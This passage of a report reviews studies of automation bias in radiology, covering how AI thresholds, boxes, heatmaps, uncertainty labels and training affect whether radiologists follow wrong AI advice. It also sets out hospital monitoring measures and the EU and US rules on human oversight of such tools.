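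Researchers disagree about which way to move thresholds partly because they are addressing different problems. Del Gaizo surveyed VA radiologists whose alerts were mostly false, and stresses specificity. Taib and colleagues found that their readers missed many of the cancers that the AI had missed, and want thresholds that account for this.

In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, three residents and three board-certified radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients using software set at two thresholds, with CT as the reference standard. Their specificity for lung opacities, such as nodules and masses, was higher at the stricter threshold (*p* < 0.001), but their sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the two.

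This is encouraging, but the radiologists read each X-ray before they saw the software's output, so they had a chance to find disease that the stricter setting left unmarked. In concurrent support, where the output is visible from the start, the same setting could cause more omission errors.

### Boxes and deleted results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists follow wrong AI advice less often if the AI draws a box around its finding, or if nobody keeps a record of what it found. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart.

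The first session had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI called each X-ray normal or abnormal and was wrong on the same 12 X-rays each time. The researchers told the radiologists either that they would save the AI's results or that they would delete them. In the last session, they saved the results and added boxes to the X-rays that the AI called abnormal. They left out of the analysis one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study.

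| X-rays on which the AI was wrong | No AI | Saved, no box | Deleted, no box | Saved, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary CT scans recommended (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Compared with the "saved, no box" session, boxes significantly reduced missed cancers (*p* = 0.04), and deletion significantly reduced unnecessary scans (*p* = 0.03). The other two improvements weren't significant. The study was small. Together, the five radiologists made 20 decisions about the four cancers and 40 about the eight normal X-rays, so each significant difference amounts to only two or three decisions.

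The effect of the boxes is also puzzling, because the AI had called the four missed cancers normal and drawn no box on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for X-rays without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

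The deletion result is consistent with radiologists' worry, reported in other studies, that overriding an AI on record is legally risky. That worry could have a larger effect in a hospital, since nobody in the experiment could be sued. But a hospital that deleted its AI results would lose the data it needs to check whether radiologists follow wrong advice.

### Do heatmaps help?

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's result. It could help a radiologist notice that the AI has reacted to something harmless, but it could also make a wrong result look well founded.

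In the mammography simulation mentioned earlier, Pesapane and colleagues tested heatmaps with six radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers the full study, which appeared in *European Radiology* in 2026. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories up or down by one step. The radiologists saw some of this wrong advice before making their own decision and some afterwards.

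| When the wrong advice appeared | Followed without a heatmap | Followed with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

In this study, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when it came with a heatmap. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, with their rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. Pesapane warned that a confident algorithm can make an error more persuasive, but that warning was about AI recommendations in general rather than heatmaps.

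The size of the benefit is uncertain. Everyone read the mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, so radiologists may have resisted more wrong advice in the last round because they knew the mammograms better. The statistical model also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts in the table, with an odds ratio of 0.56 rather than about 0.38 for advice shown first.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped readers notice them. If the heatmaps came from the AI's original analysis, they could have contradicted the altered categories and revealed the errors. When a real AI mistakes harmless tissue for cancer, its heatmap would usually highlight that same tissue.

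An earlier experiment with many more radiologists found no benefit from explaining the AI's suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate both breasts on 15 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. Some radiologists could see only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others could open both a heatmap and a chart of features behind the suggestion. Diagnostic errors didn't differ significantly between these groups. Across the whole experiment, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

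The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, but they rarely looked at the chart for more than two seconds. Because Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups, practice can't explain their result, though it might explain Pesapane's. But the experiment had seven groups with an average of 13 radiologists each, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so this study doesn't show how people respond to a heatmap from a mistaken AI either.

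Smaller studies suggest that display format matters less than whether the AI is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants saw a heatmap and a yes-or-no AI decision after giving their own first answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

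More information can also take longer to read. *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format* compared AI results shown as one word, a probability graph, a heatmap, or a heatmap with a graph. Five radiologists and three residents used these formats to look for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They rarely changed their minds with any format, but the more complex formats tended to slow them down.

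### Labels for uncertain results

Software can also label its results as reliable or uncertain. This helps only if the labels are accurate and radiologists respond to them appropriately.

There is some good evidence that an AI's certainty labels can be accurate. RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* (2025) describes a study in which the AI labelled its result as certain for 38% of exams. Its AUC was 0.96 for those exams and 0.87 for the others. In a simulated workflow, the AI alone assessed the exams labelled certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The results were almost the same as with standard double reading, with 6.6 cancers detected per 1,000 women against 6.7, and 23.6 recalls against 23.9.

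But the study reanalysed old exams, so it didn't test whether radiologists use such a label well. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* notes that this design couldn't capture changes in how radiologists would read the remaining cases.

At the RSNA conference in December 2026, Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a display meant to guide radiologists directly. It sorts mammograms into reliable positive results, reliable negative results and uncertain results, for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*).

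| | Without AI | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity figure as 93%.) Specificity, PPV and AUC didn't differ significantly. It is odd for sensitivity to rise this much without a clear change in specificity or AUC, so the study may have been too small to measure them well. The test was also far from screening conditions, judging by its negative predictive values. Without AI, about a third of the mammograms classed as negative showed cancer, whereas in screening well over 99% of women with a negative result are free of it.

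The results make the display promising, but they don't show that it reduces automation bias. That would require comparing how often radiologists follow wrong AI results when the zones are shown and when they aren't. Errors in the "reliable" zones should be counted separately, because a radiologist who learns to distrust uncertain results may also learn to trust the others too much. If the AI misses a cancer and labels the exam a reliable negative, the radiologist has even less reason to search it carefully.

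Radiologists might do better if the software hid its uncertain results altogether, because such results did harm in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. But the uncertainty zones still show radiologists that the AI was unsure, which could make them more suspicious of a normal exam.

### Warnings and practice

Hospitals could also teach radiologists about the AI's mistakes. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested a simple version of this by randomly assigning some participants to watch a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both before reading. Diagnostic errors didn't differ significantly between these groups and a group that saw no video.

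General warnings that AI makes mistakes may fail because radiologists can't use them to identify which results are wrong. Radiologists then have to doubt every alert equally, which could lead to automation neglect. If they know instead that a head CT tool often mistakes calcifications for bleeding, they can look for calcifications.

Pesapane and colleagues recommend more specific training, with examples of common AI failures and discussion of cases where radiologists and the AI disagreed. Dratsch has suggested teaching radiologists how the system reaches its results, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested as a remedy. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and they still combined its predictions with their own judgement poorly.

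Training that consists only of AI errors could also do harm. Radiologists who practise on a set in which half the alerts are false might expect as many false alerts from a tool whose alerts are 90% true. A good test would randomly assign radiologists to practise with feedback on a realistic mix of correct and wrong results. It would then use new scans to measure how many true alerts they reject and how many false ones they accept.

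### What a hospital should record

Experiments can't show how a particular tool will affect a particular department, so hospitals also need to monitor the tool in use. They need to log evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right, because an override rate alone doesn't show this.

| Entry for each scan | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| AI result, score, threshold and software version | To separate changes in the software from changes in behaviour |
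| Time the result appeared | To see whether it came before, during or after the read |
| Times the radiologist opened the scan and the AI result | To separate deliberate overrides from alerts that nobody saw |
| Provisional reading, where there is one, and final report | To see whether the AI changed the radiologist's mind |
| Reader and shift | To find groups or times with more errors |
| Later reference diagnosis and its source | To establish who was right |

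The hospital can then calculate these measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts rejected | True alerts rejected ÷ all true alerts | Automation neglect or alert fatigue |
| False alerts accepted | False alerts accepted ÷ all false alerts | Commission errors |
| Unflagged disease missed | Unflagged cases missed ÷ all unflagged cases of disease | Omission errors |
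| Helpful switches | Wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that a correct AI contradicted | Rejection of good advice |
| Harmful switches | Correct first answers abandoned ÷ correct first answers that a wrong AI contradicted | Acceptance of bad advice |
| Late alerts | Alerts after the scan was open ÷ all alerts | Triage that doesn't work as triage |

Omission errors are the hardest to measure because they are hidden among thousands of scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. Suppose the VA had experts reread a random 1,000 of the 52,281 head CTs with no alert and no reported bleeding, and they found none. The true rate of missed bleeds could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval), or about 157 bleeds. A hospital could improve its odds of finding missed bleeds by sampling more heavily from scans that scored just below the threshold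 and from patients who later returned with symptoms. It would then have to weight the results so that the extra sampling didn't distort the estimated rate.

Splitting the measures by reader, shift and software version leaves few cases in each group. If a radiologist rejects 10 of 100 true alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate is about 6% to 17%. The median radiologist in the eight-site study received about one embolism alert every two months, and at that rate would need more than 16 years to receive 100. For a tool that alerts this rarely, the hospital should pool radiologists' results to compare shifts and versions, and avoid ranking individuals. After each update, it could also run the old and new versions on the same scans with known diagnoses to see which alerts changed.

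Even with a log of this kind, a hospital can't distinguish automation bias from ordinary misses without unaided readings. It could get these by hiding the AI's output on a small random sample of non-urgent scans while still recording it. If radiologists found more of the cases the AI missed when they couldn't see its output, the hospital would have direct evidence of omission errors caused by automation bias.

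Someone also has to act on the monitoring results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the example of a head CT tool to distinguish between correcting a single result and fixing the system that produced it. A radiologist can override a false alert, but a senior radiologist who audits many scans, or a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy, is more likely to notice a pattern. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The people who read the log should be able to get the threshold changed or the tool switched off.

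Logging every override could lead radiologists to recommend more unnecessary scans, as keeping the AI's result on file appeared to do in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment. Hospitals might reduce this risk by using the log to improve the tool and the workflow rather than to discipline radiologists. The log could also help a radiologist in court, because it would contain the local error rates that made mock jurors more sympathetic to overrides.

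### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, and can disregard or override it.

The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software in the EU. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had entered into force and delayed the high-risk duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties wouldn't apply directly, so the requirement could change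 again.

Article 14 doesn't require a particular place in the workflow for the AI output, an unaided first read or a maximum number of alerts. A provider might try to meet the article's automation bias provision with a warning in the instructions, but the video experiment gives little reason to think a warning alone would change what radiologists do.

The Act will also require hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for cancer screening, where a missed cancer may not become apparent for a year or more.

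In the US, the FDA's device categories affect placement more directly. The triage category covers software that notifies clinicians about urgent scans. By definition, this software doesn't mark a location on the original image or remove scans from the reading queue, so a rule-out tool doesn't fit the category. Manufacturers have to show that triage software triages effectively. Detection software can mark suspicious regions, and its manufacturers have to show that it improves readers' performance.

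Late triage alerts like those in the embolism study blur this distinction because they can influence the diagnosis, even though the manufacturer may never have tested their effect on radiologists' accuracy. Neither category limits how many false alerts a radiologist may receive from all of a hospital's tools combined.

In January 2024, radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. It warns that automation bias can make radiologists worse at overseeing AI, describes the opposite tendency to reject AI advice, and says both need more research. The statement isn't binding, so a hospital that wants a limit on alerts has to set one itself.
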